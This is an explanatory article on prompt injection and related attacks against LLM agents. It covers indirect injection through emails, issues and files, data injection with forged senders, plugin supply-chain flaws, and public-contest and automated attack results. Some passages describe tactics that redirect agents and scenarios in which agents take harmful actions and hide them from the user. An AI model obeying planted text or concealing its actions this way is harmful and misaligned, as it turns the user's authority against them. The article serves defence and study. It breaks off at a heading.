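# Prompt injection, persuasion and tool calls: where LLM agents are exposed while they interact

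## What is an LLM agent, and what is prompt injection?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like read a mailbox, run a command or book a flight. Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around LLMs. An attacker gets text in front of the model, the model treats that text as an instruction, and the application does something that its developer or user did not want. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on LLM applications. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed this out in December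 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

### One cycle of the agent loop

For example, a user might ask a mail assistant to summarise their unread mail. The assistant has three tools, one each for reading mail, searching the user's files and sending mail.

Before the user types anything, the developer has written a system instruction that sets out the assistant's role and lists its tools. This instruction and the user's request form the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request for software to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function reads mail, and the argument restricts it to unread messages. A program around the model, not the model itself, runs the function with the user's access rights and adds the output, called the tool result, to the context. In this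 case, the tool result is the full text of all the unread messages.

Then the cycle begins again with a longer context. The model may call another tool, perhaps to find a file that one of the messages mentions, or it may write the summary and stop. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this alternation of reasoning, action and observation as the typical design for agents. Many developers connect agents to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

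Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, a proposal for auditing tool calls before they run, put one step of the loop into symbols:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

$T_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, made up of a function name and its arguments, or nothing if the model calls no tool. $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent. The brackets contain its context: the system instruction $I_{\text{sys}}$, the user's request $I_u$, the history $H_{t-1}$ of earlier calls and results, and outside content $C_t$, such as an email or a web page.

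Of the four inputs, the developer wrote $I_{\text{sys}}$ and the user wrote $I_u$, but anyone who knows the user's address can write part of $C_t$. The formula doesn't limit this outside content to supplying facts for the summary, so it can also influence which function the model calls next and with what arguments. What the agent reads at one step becomes part of the history at the next, so a message opened early in a task can still affect a call made much later.

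### Role markers are text too

Developers label the parts of a model's input with a chat template, a fixed format particular to each model that puts separate markers before the system instruction, the user's words and each tool result. The template then joins everything into one sequence of tokens, and, as Hofer and colleagues explain, only the markers distinguish the parts. The model processes a sentence in an email by the same mechanism as a sentence from the developer. Because the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, they can make the model more likely to treat a tool result as data rather than instructions, but they can't guarantee it. Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, which makes correct treatment more likely but still doesn't guarantee it.

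Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how weak role markers can be inside the model. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role marker in turn, and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded the text. Because the wording stayed the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to text whose style and marker disagreed. Text that sounded like a user's request still registered mostly as user text when it was under a tool marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

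That is good evidence for a mechanism, though not a complete one, since three in ten attempts failed even in the most confused group. The mechanism explains why labelling alone disappoints, because whoever writes the email can still choose how it sounds, even though the application's developer or the model's provider controls the markers.

### From a translation trick to indirect injection

Prompt injection was discovered before agents were common. In 2022 programmers were building applications on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed. The security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI that May. In September Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, given a text to translate, followed a command in the text instead of translating it. A day later the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in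 *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He modelled the term on SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a visitor types a fragment of database code into a field meant for something else, such as a name, and poorly written software pastes it into a command and runs it. Within the week, strangers on Twitter were using prompt injection to make a recruitment company's automated account post absurd messages.

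Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database engine never interprets the input as code. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. David C reached a similar view two and a half years later. A language model only predicts the next token and doesn't separate commands from data as a database does, so it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as reliably as SQL injection.

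In all these early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed text meant to override the agent's instructions. This is direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker and the user are the same person. They argued that once an application retrieves web pages or documents, the line between data and instructions blurs, and someone with no access to the application can plant text where it is likely to look. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads while serving an innocent user. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. They also warned that an assistant that reads email, looks up personal data and sends replies could pass an injection on to other people's inboxes.

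In the notation above, a direct attack alters $I_u$ and an indirect one alters $C_t$. For the mail assistant, the two differ mostly in who is harmed. A user who injects text directly is usually trying to get around the developer's restrictions, while a stranger who sends a doctored email is attacking the user, who only asked for a summary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "agent hijacking" for an indirect injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions.

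Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though the two are often confused. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training to obtain content that the model would normally refuse to produce, and the attacker is typically the user. In a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. However, the security company Pillar Security notes that both OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, on the grounds that both attacks use crafted input.

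The narrower usage is more helpful for a defender. Suppose a planted message leads the mail assistant to send a tax return to a stranger. Emailing a document is an ordinary request, and the assistant would be right to carry it out if the user had made it. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous content would not catch this, because the problem is that the request came from the planted message instead of the user.

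### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called a program in that position a "confused deputy". The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

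The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is misled into using it for someone who has none. According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A file name alone would no longer be enough to open a file.

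The mail assistant fits the description closely. It can search the user's files and send mail in the user's name, and the sender of an email can do neither. If the email's text shapes the next tool call, the sender can use both abilities through the assistant. The remedy for the compiler does not work for a model, however. A compiler writes statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A model produces every tool call through the same computation over a single text, and no line of code records whether a given call originated with the user or with the email. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot count on removing the confusion. He suggests that a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk may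 be a poor use for an LLM.

### Attack success rate

Prompt injection risk is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is how often the attacker reaches the goal. It can be calculated as the share of attempts that succeed or as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is a test situation with a legitimate user task, a place where outside text enters, and a harmful action the attacker tries to bring about.

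The share of attacks that succeed against a model can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best, with 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts succeeding. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35.1%, which is about seventy times the success rate per attempt.

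Some of that gap is plain arithmetic. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less uniform than the formula assumes. If the participants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly, each scenario would have received around 320, and the formula would predict successful attacks in four scenarios out of five. Attacks succeeded in just over one in three. Even allowing for uneven effort, this suggests that the weakness was concentrated, with attacks succeeding repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others.

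CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff tried attacks with five different goals, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when they repeated each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the rate would have risen to practically 100%. CAISI also warned against relying on the average, because the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

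Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Participants in the competition could watch an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives 3.2% overall; dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. In most of their scenarios, the attack had to produce the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final reply. AgentDojo, the test environment that both CAISI and Hofer and colleagues used, checks only whether the action took place. If an attack made a mail assistant forward a file and the assistant then mentioned it in its summary, the attack would succeed in AgentDojo but fail in most of the competition's scenarios.

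Published attack success rates do not always make clear how many attempts they cover. Hofer and colleagues give a success rate of about 5% for their strongest attack on GPT-5, and 30% for success within four attempts. Four attempts at 5% can reach 20% at most, so either the 5% is loosely rounded or the two figures come from different sets of runs. Developers also differ in how they report results. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 gave results on one benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks.

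An attack success rate of zero needs the same care. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000, and this limit applies only to attackers like the ones who tried. Willison (2026) made the point about attackers when discussing an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He thought recent training had made injection much harder, but he still advised against deploying an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

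## Why are agents most exposed while they interact?

Most research on the security of LLM agents deals with agents that are already running, but the evidence that they are most exposed then is weaker than the volume of research suggests. In September and October 2026, security teams disclosed two cases in which coding agents were open to attack before anyone had typed anything to them.

The answer depends on what "exposed" means. It could mean how many people can reach the agent, how likely an attempt to manipulate it is to work, or how much damage follows if it does.

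### Who can reach an agent, and when

The provider's staff, its suppliers and anyone whose writing ends up in the training data can affect a model during training. The last group is large, but its members have little control over what their text does to the finished model. None of the studies below measured attacks at this stage, so they can help us compare only installation and live use.

At installation, someone sets up the agent, decides what it may do and adds plugins, which are packages of extra code and instructions. Plugin publishers, the operators of plugin marketplaces and anyone who steals either group's credentials have access at this stage. Red Hat (2026) found that plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. In the set-up it describes, nothing checks updates either, so a single malicious change reaches everyone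 who installs the plugin afterwards. One component can also call another, which can call a third, although the user agreed only to the installation and not to each of these steps.

While an agent is interacting, anyone who can put text where it will read it can try to manipulate it. At Black Hat in 2026, researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code in Anthropic's own GitHub repository by planting instructions in an issue, a public report of a software problem. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, this let them run their own code, read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic issued several patches. Filing an issue on a public project usually requires only a free account, whereas tampering with a plugin requires control of someone's repository.

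### What makes the running loop vulnerable

Ling, Yu and colleagues reviewed 247 papers on agent security in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (2026). They describe an agent as a set of seven connected parts:

$$A = \langle I, P, D, T, M, O, C \rangle$$

An agent has seven parts: incoming text ($I$), planning ($P$), the decision to take a particular step ($D$), the running of a tool ($T$), memory ($M$), output and its side effects ($O$), and communication with other agents, monitors or people ($C$). Ling and colleagues locate the danger mainly in the movement from one part to another. A stranger's sentence does no harm as incoming text, but it can if it goes on to shape the agent's planning, its decision and then the running of a tool.

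Lasting memory carries the feedback between steps into later tasks. If a mail assistant saves a note based on a doctored email, it may consult that note a week later, with nothing to show where the idea came from. *Agent-Fence*, a paper by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tested two agent designs with lasting memory, repeated attempts and delegation switched off one at a time. Without lasting memory, attacks through poisoned documents or the agent's planning succeeded up to 35% less often.

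The agent also holds the user's authority, which makes it a confused deputy. When Puppala and colleagues gave agents more authority by loosening their settings, for instance by allowing more tools or weakening the sandbox, attacks that abused code execution rose from 22% to 49%, and attacks that abused delegation between agents rose from 18% to 46%. An agent that has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out is especially dangerous, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

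Finally, an agent's mistakes become actions. A misled chatbot writes a bad answer, and a person may notice before acting on it. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, points out that coding agents run commands on the developer's machine by themselves. This makes them productive because they can install software, run tests and apply patches without someone approving each step, but a harmful command may have finished before anyone reads about it.

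These are all good reasons to worry about a running agent, but only two are specific to interaction. Strangers can give the agent input, and the result of one step feeds into the next. The other reasons also apply while someone is installing an agent, because a malicious plugin has the user's authority too, and its errors and its author's intentions become actions just as directly.

### Do the phase maps measure exposure?

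Both *Agent-Fence* and the survey divide an agent's work into phases and place attacks within them, but neither shows where agents are weakest.

Puppala and colleagues define 14 classes of attack and place them in a diagram along four phases, in which the agent gathers context, plans, acts and writes up its findings. They refer readers to a table for which attacks belong to which phase, but the table lists only each attack's name and a reference.

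The study measured how often each class of attack broke each of eight agent designs. All eight ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and worked through 91 question-answering tasks. Averaged over all the attacks that applied, the rate of security breaks ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Attacks that ran up the user's costs succeeded most often, at 62%, followed by confusing the agent about who had authority (54%), poisoning documents (47%) and manipulating planning (44%). Direct and indirect prompt injection each succeeded less than 20% of the time.

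I would not lean heavily on these figures.

They conflict with another table in the same paper, which marks direct injection as a material exposure in all eight designs, meaning a success rate of at least 30% in each. Confusion about authority has the opposite problem, because its 54% average is too high to fit that table unless the average leaves some designs out. The table marks only one design as materially exposed to it. Even if attacks on that design always succeeded and the rate for the other seven was just under 30%, the average across all eight would be about 39%.

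The bigger limitation for comparing phases is the choice of attacker. Puppala and colleagues considered only attackers who act after deployment, through the text and data that the agent takes in. Their experiment therefore can't show whether someone who tampers with a plugin before the user installs it would do better or worse.

Ling and colleagues surveyed 247 papers, all about security problems tied to an agent's behaviour, and sorted them by stage of the running loop. Planning appears in 227 papers, input in 225, tool execution in 209, decisions in 166, output in 151 and memory in 82, with many papers counted under several stages. Training and installation have no stage of their own. The closest category to a compromised plugin is probably "malicious tools", which appears in 34 papers, compared with 142 for prompt injection. Ling and colleagues warn that such counts reflect what researchers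 find interesting, and that a less popular topic may matter more in practice. More than two thirds of the papers were preprints.

### Does it matter when the agent reads the planted text?

An attack on a running agent can work only if the agent reads the attacker's text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on where in a task that text appears. The study ran 460 trials on 20 scenarios, four for each of five attack goals: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising someone's access rights and deleting data. Each scenario had a user's request and a sequence of three tools that would fulfil it.

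Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of one tool and left the others unchanged. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool call that acts on the world, but not if the agent only mentioned it in a reply. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and ran 20 trials for each position. Another 20 trials had no planted text, and none of these was wrongly counted as a successful attack.

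| Position of the planted text | Trials in which the agent reached it | Trials in which it obeyed | Attack success rate, out of 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st tool | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2nd tool | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3rd tool | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4th tool | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5th tool | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Text planted later in the tool sequence fooled the agent less often, mostly because the agent stopped before reaching it, not because the agent became harder to fool as it worked. In one scenario, the user asked what meetings they had that week, and the agent checked the calendar, answered and finished. When the text was planted in the contact list, the second tool in the sequence, the agent never opened the list. Text in the fourth or fifth position was even harder to reach, because no scenario needed more than three tools and the agent could get that far only by making extra calls.

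Rashidi separates the two influences with a simple product, where $d$ is the position of the planted text:

$$\text{ASR}(d) = P(\text{reach} \mid d) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{reach}, d)$$

At the first tool, the agent reached 90% of the instructions and obeyed 67% of those, or 60% overall. At the second, it reached 35% and obeyed 57% of those, or 20% overall. If it had still obeyed 67% of the instructions it reached, the second figure would have been 23%, so nearly all of the drop from 60% to 20% comes from the agent reaching fewer instructions.

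It is unclear whether resistance also grew, and Rashidi gives two answers. In the results section, he attributes the decline after the second tool to tasks ending early and rules out any change in resistance. In the discussion section, he notes that the agent obeyed 12 of the 18 instructions it reached at the first tool, then 4 of 7, 2 of 7, 0 of 4 and 0 of 1 at later tools, and treats this as a second layer of protection. Earlier harmless results might keep the agent on its task. But tasks that reach a third or fourth tool differ from those that end after one, and there are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

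The file-reading tasks show that attackers benefit from placing text in something the agent has to read, not from an early position in itself. To summarise a report, an agent must first search for it and then open it. Attacks on these tasks succeeded in two of four scenarios at the first tool and three of four at the second. This weakens Rashidi's case for filtering only the first tool result, which is that it accounted for 12 of the 18 successes. That share depends on the experiment having planted text equally often at every position. A real attacker who knew about the filter could plant text in the file instead, as Rashidi acknowledges.

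The same 20 scenarios produced no successful attacks at any position against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When the planted text was at the first tool, Haiku called no tools in 9 trials, so it could not have read the text. In the other 11, it called a tool and did not obey the text. Rashidi warns that Haiku's attack success rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools every time, but these 11 trials suggest otherwise. If Haiku had obeyed two thirds of the instructions it encountered, as GPT-4o-mini did, the chance of it disobeying 11 in a row would be less than one in 100,000. The warning is still partly valid, since an agent that avoids its tools is safer partly because it does less.

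The wording of the planted text probably mattered too. With the text at the first tool, a plain instruction succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 5 of 20 trials, one that appealed to helpfulness in 11, one that claimed authority in 12, and one that assigned the agent a new role in 15. Rashidi compared each version only with the one claiming authority and found no statistically significant difference. However, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004 when the plain instruction is compared directly with the one assigning a new role.

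Rashidi also varied the number of turns the agent could take, but the paper's results conflict. In an overview diagram, Rashidi gives a 10% attack success rate at the first tool under a three-turn limit and concludes that the limit blocks attacks. The main results give 60% under limits of three and five turns and 65% under a limit of seven. The detailed counts support the main results, with 12 successes in 20 trials under the three-turn limit, so a tighter limit seems to have offered no protection.

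These results all come from small samples. With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% figure runs from 39% to 78%. The tools were simulated, and both models were old by the end of 2026. The study is most useful for its distinction between an agent reaching an instruction and obeying it, because malicious code in a plugin requires neither and runs once the software loads it.

### Attacks that need no conversation

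A publisher could replace a plugin's harmless code with something worse after a marketplace has reviewed it. Marketplaces usually guard against this by pinning the plugin, which means recording an identifier for the exact version the reviewers saw. In September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR disclosed that this precaution failed in four major coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to match its pin.

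Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plugin that a user had installed long before from a marketplace they trusted. The user would not have to click anything or talk to the agent, and the new code would have all of the user's access.

Constantin (2026), a news report also titled *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

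AIR uses the disclosure to advertise its own plugin marketplace, so its broader claims warrant caution. Its figure of "millions of agents" counts vulnerable agents, not attacked ones. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but the same post mentions its earlier work on 925 hijacked skills (another kind of add-on) that affected 134,000 agents. There is little doubt that the flaw itself is real, since two of the four vendors patched it.

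The second case was an actual attack. On 29 October 2026, someone placed an altered version of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, the extension was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It sent out details about each machine and tried to set up a hidden way to log in remotely. The remote login would usually have failed because of errors in the attacker's code and the lack of administrator rights on most machines, but the extension still left the attacker's access key behind.

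Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, cites a later notice that adds version 2.1.312. The summary also reports an Anthropic employee's statement that the copies on Anthropic's own channels were safe.

Neither attack required anyone to mislead a language model. Plugin4Shell was a missing check in ordinary software, and the altered extension would have worked much the same way in a product that wasn't an agent. These weaknesses aren't new to agents, but a developer whose machine now holds an attacker's key is harmed all the same. Agents also make this old problem worse, because their users add third-party components that run with broad permissions and, in some products, update themselves.

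Attackers move between installation and interaction. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an AI agent stole marketplace credentials and published a malicious editor extension. The extension launched any coding agents it found, gave them the loosest possible permissions, and prompted them to gather secrets, so an installed component became a source of hostile text. An attack can also start with hostile text and lead to an installation. In October, Forever Security reported an instruction file, left in a Downloads folder, that was written to get Codex to install a malicious package.

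### How far the claim holds

Agents are most exposed while they interact, if exposure means the number of people who can reach them. Anyone can send an email or file a public issue, but an attack through installation requires control of a repository, a marketplace or someone's credentials.

A single attack seems more likely to work at installation than during interaction. Malicious code runs whenever the software loads it, though it can still fail, as the Cursor attacker's errors show. Planted text works only if the agent reads it and then follows it, and in the public injection competition only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. An installation attack can also reach thousands of people through one compromised file. A planted web page might reach as many, but each agent that reads it may ignore it.

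None of these studies counted attacks at installation and during interaction across the same set of agents, so they can't properly rank the two. "Most exposed" is therefore more a judgement about the kind of weakness than a measured result. The best argument for it is that Anthropic and OpenAI could close Plugin4Shell by checking a version code, but there is no equivalent check for whether a sentence in an email should influence what the agent does next.

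## How does text planted in an email, web page or file redirect an agent?

An attacker who wants to redirect someone else's agent has to put text where the agent will read it. That text can give the agent a new instruction, or it can give the agent false information, so that following the user's own instruction produces a result the user never intended.

### Where outsiders can write

Anyone who knows a user's email address can send mail to it. The owner of a web page writes most of the text, but customers add reviews, readers add comments and advertisers fill the sidebars. Strangers can comment on a public software project or propose changes to its code. Other people can put a document on the user's own machine through a shared folder, and every member of a group chat can post messages in it.

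Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may be possible without any input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts mail as it arrives would read a planted message before the user asked for anything.

The attacker is allowed to write in all these places, so ordinary access controls don't help. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. A web page's author is entitled to decide what the page says, and a tool's provider is entitled to decide what data the tool returns, but neither is entitled to redefine the user's task.

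### Why a harmful step close to the task is hard to notice

In their public competition, Dziemian and colleagues kept every harmful action within the kind of work the agent was already doing, which makes the harm harder to spot. In one scenario, a user asks a mail assistant to check for urgent messages, and the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user would miss the deadline. Mail assistants do this kind of thing all day, whereas the user or a monitoring program could spot a transfer of money to a stranger because it has nothing to do with the request. In another scenario, a coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug inserted a backdoor instead.

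A harmful step of this kind also uses tools that the task needs anyway, so the developer can't simply remove them.

Planted text can also blend in. Hofer and colleagues sorted the texts that had fooled agents in their experiments into two groups. Coercive texts claim the authority to cancel the user's task. These often worked on the first try against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The texts that did work on GPT-5 looked like the document the agent expected to find, or presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. In one case, text planted in a bill gave payment details in the usual format for a bill. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but still included the details in its plan.

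A filter that looks for commands and attempts to override instructions might catch the coercive texts, but it would find little to flag in the bill.

### False data with no command in it

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study attacks that change what the agent believes about its data and leave the user's instruction alone. They divide the data an agent reads into two parts. Trusted data, $D_T$, comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to a message. Untrusted data, $D_U$, is whatever an outsider can write, such as the body of the message. The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part, and $I$ stands for the legitimate instructions. In an ordinary instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text belonged to the instructions:

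$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In a data injection, it behaves almost as if that text belonged to the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

For example, a stranger's email might contain text formatted to look like a second email, with a colleague's address in the sender field. Although the mail service recorded only one message, from the stranger, the model may read it as two, one of them from the colleague. If it does, and the user has asked for a summary of what the colleague wrote, the agent will summarize the stranger's text as if the colleague had written it.

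Ordinary software uses fixed punctuation rules to separate fields, and it rejects a fake separator that breaks those rules. A model infers the structure from the whole text, so even a rough imitation of a separator can work. This is also why escaping doesn't reliably stop prompt injection, though marking special characters as plain text in this way is a standard protection against SQL injection.

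Choi and colleagues tried the technique on six models. It succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% with data describing the elements of a web page. They then tested agents protected by leading defences against prompt injection. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while planted false data succeeded 50% of the time in the worst case. The contrast makes sense because those defences try to stop data from acting as an instruction, and the false data doesn't act as one.

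The researchers also demonstrated attacks on real products. Browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked on elements the attacker had chosen. A comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run harmful commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

Choi and colleagues conclude that agents should keep trusted and untrusted data apart. That would help with forged senders, but it would help less with a stranger's email that lies about what the user owes. The lie is in the message body, where the sender's text is supposed to be, and the agent may have to rely on that text to do its job.

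### How often people succeeded in a public contest

The largest body of evidence on planted instructions comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues report. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with a $40,000 prize pool, and the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped design the scenarios. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

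The organisers wrote 41 scenarios and left four, from an opening round, out of the published rates. In each one, the agent was partway through a task for a user, and the participant filled in a single gap in something the agent had read, such as a review, a configuration file or an advert. In 32 scenarios, a successful attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, then a language model read the agent's final reply and scored how well it hid both the action and the planted text. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

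The second check matters because most users read only the final reply. Agents usually keep a log of their tool calls, but it can be too long to read closely. A user who learns from the reply that the assistant forwarded a file can at least try to limit the damage.

This double criterion lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Where the action can't be undone, as with many payments, the 2% is more relevant than the 0.5%.

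The rates also varied by type of agent:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, health care, finance and similar) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (screenshots, mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

These results don't establish that coding agents are safer. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, so these scenarios may resemble the models' safety training more closely than the partly simulated tool-use scenarios do. Three of the models can't process images, so the computer-use results exclude them. Some models also departed from the overall order. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed almost twice as often in computer use (16.2%) as in tool use (8.9%), and Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern at much lower rates (1.1% and 0.6%).

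No single tactic did much better than the overall rate of 3.2%. The most successful one, imitating the agent's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to set its doubts aside worked in 4.1%, and offering rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%. Some texts still worked widely with small changes. One group of 63 near-identical attacks, which all presented the situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

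The participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. The organisers asked providers to switch off their separate filters, and most of the models ran without an extended reasoning step. But participants had only one turn, so they couldn't build on the agent's first response. The newest models tested date from late 2025.

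Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That seems too strong, because successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. A team of only such people might well have succeeded more often.

### Can a program write the planted text?

Hofer and colleagues tested whether software could write the planted text for an attacker. They took five ordinary tasks and four harmful goals from each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and workplace chat) and combined them into 80 pairs. They compared two automated methods. The first, which needs access to the model's internals, repeatedly swaps individual tokens around a fixed instruction. In the second, which needs only the agent's responses, one language model writes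 candidate texts, another scores how close the agent came to obeying, and the program generates variations on the best.

The second method requires less access but did much better. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in about 45% of trials, compared with about 24% for token swapping. Choosing the replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using the model's internals to choose them, which suggests that meaning matters more here than precise tuning.

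Against GPT-5, the second method's success rate fell to between 4.5% and 4.7%. A general text designed to work across many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for texts tailored to one task. The 30% probably reflects up to 24 trials per pair, because Hofer and colleagues tested each of four texts six times, which would explain why it is higher than the 5% average noted earlier.

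The general text matters more in practice because an outsider rarely knows what the user will ask for. However, it never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the process that produced the text.

When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the general text instead of GPT-5, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. If that pattern holds, better models will write more effective attacks. GPT-5 was protected partly because it tended to ask the user for more details before acting, and planted text usually depends on the agent acting without checking with the user.

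### Attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones

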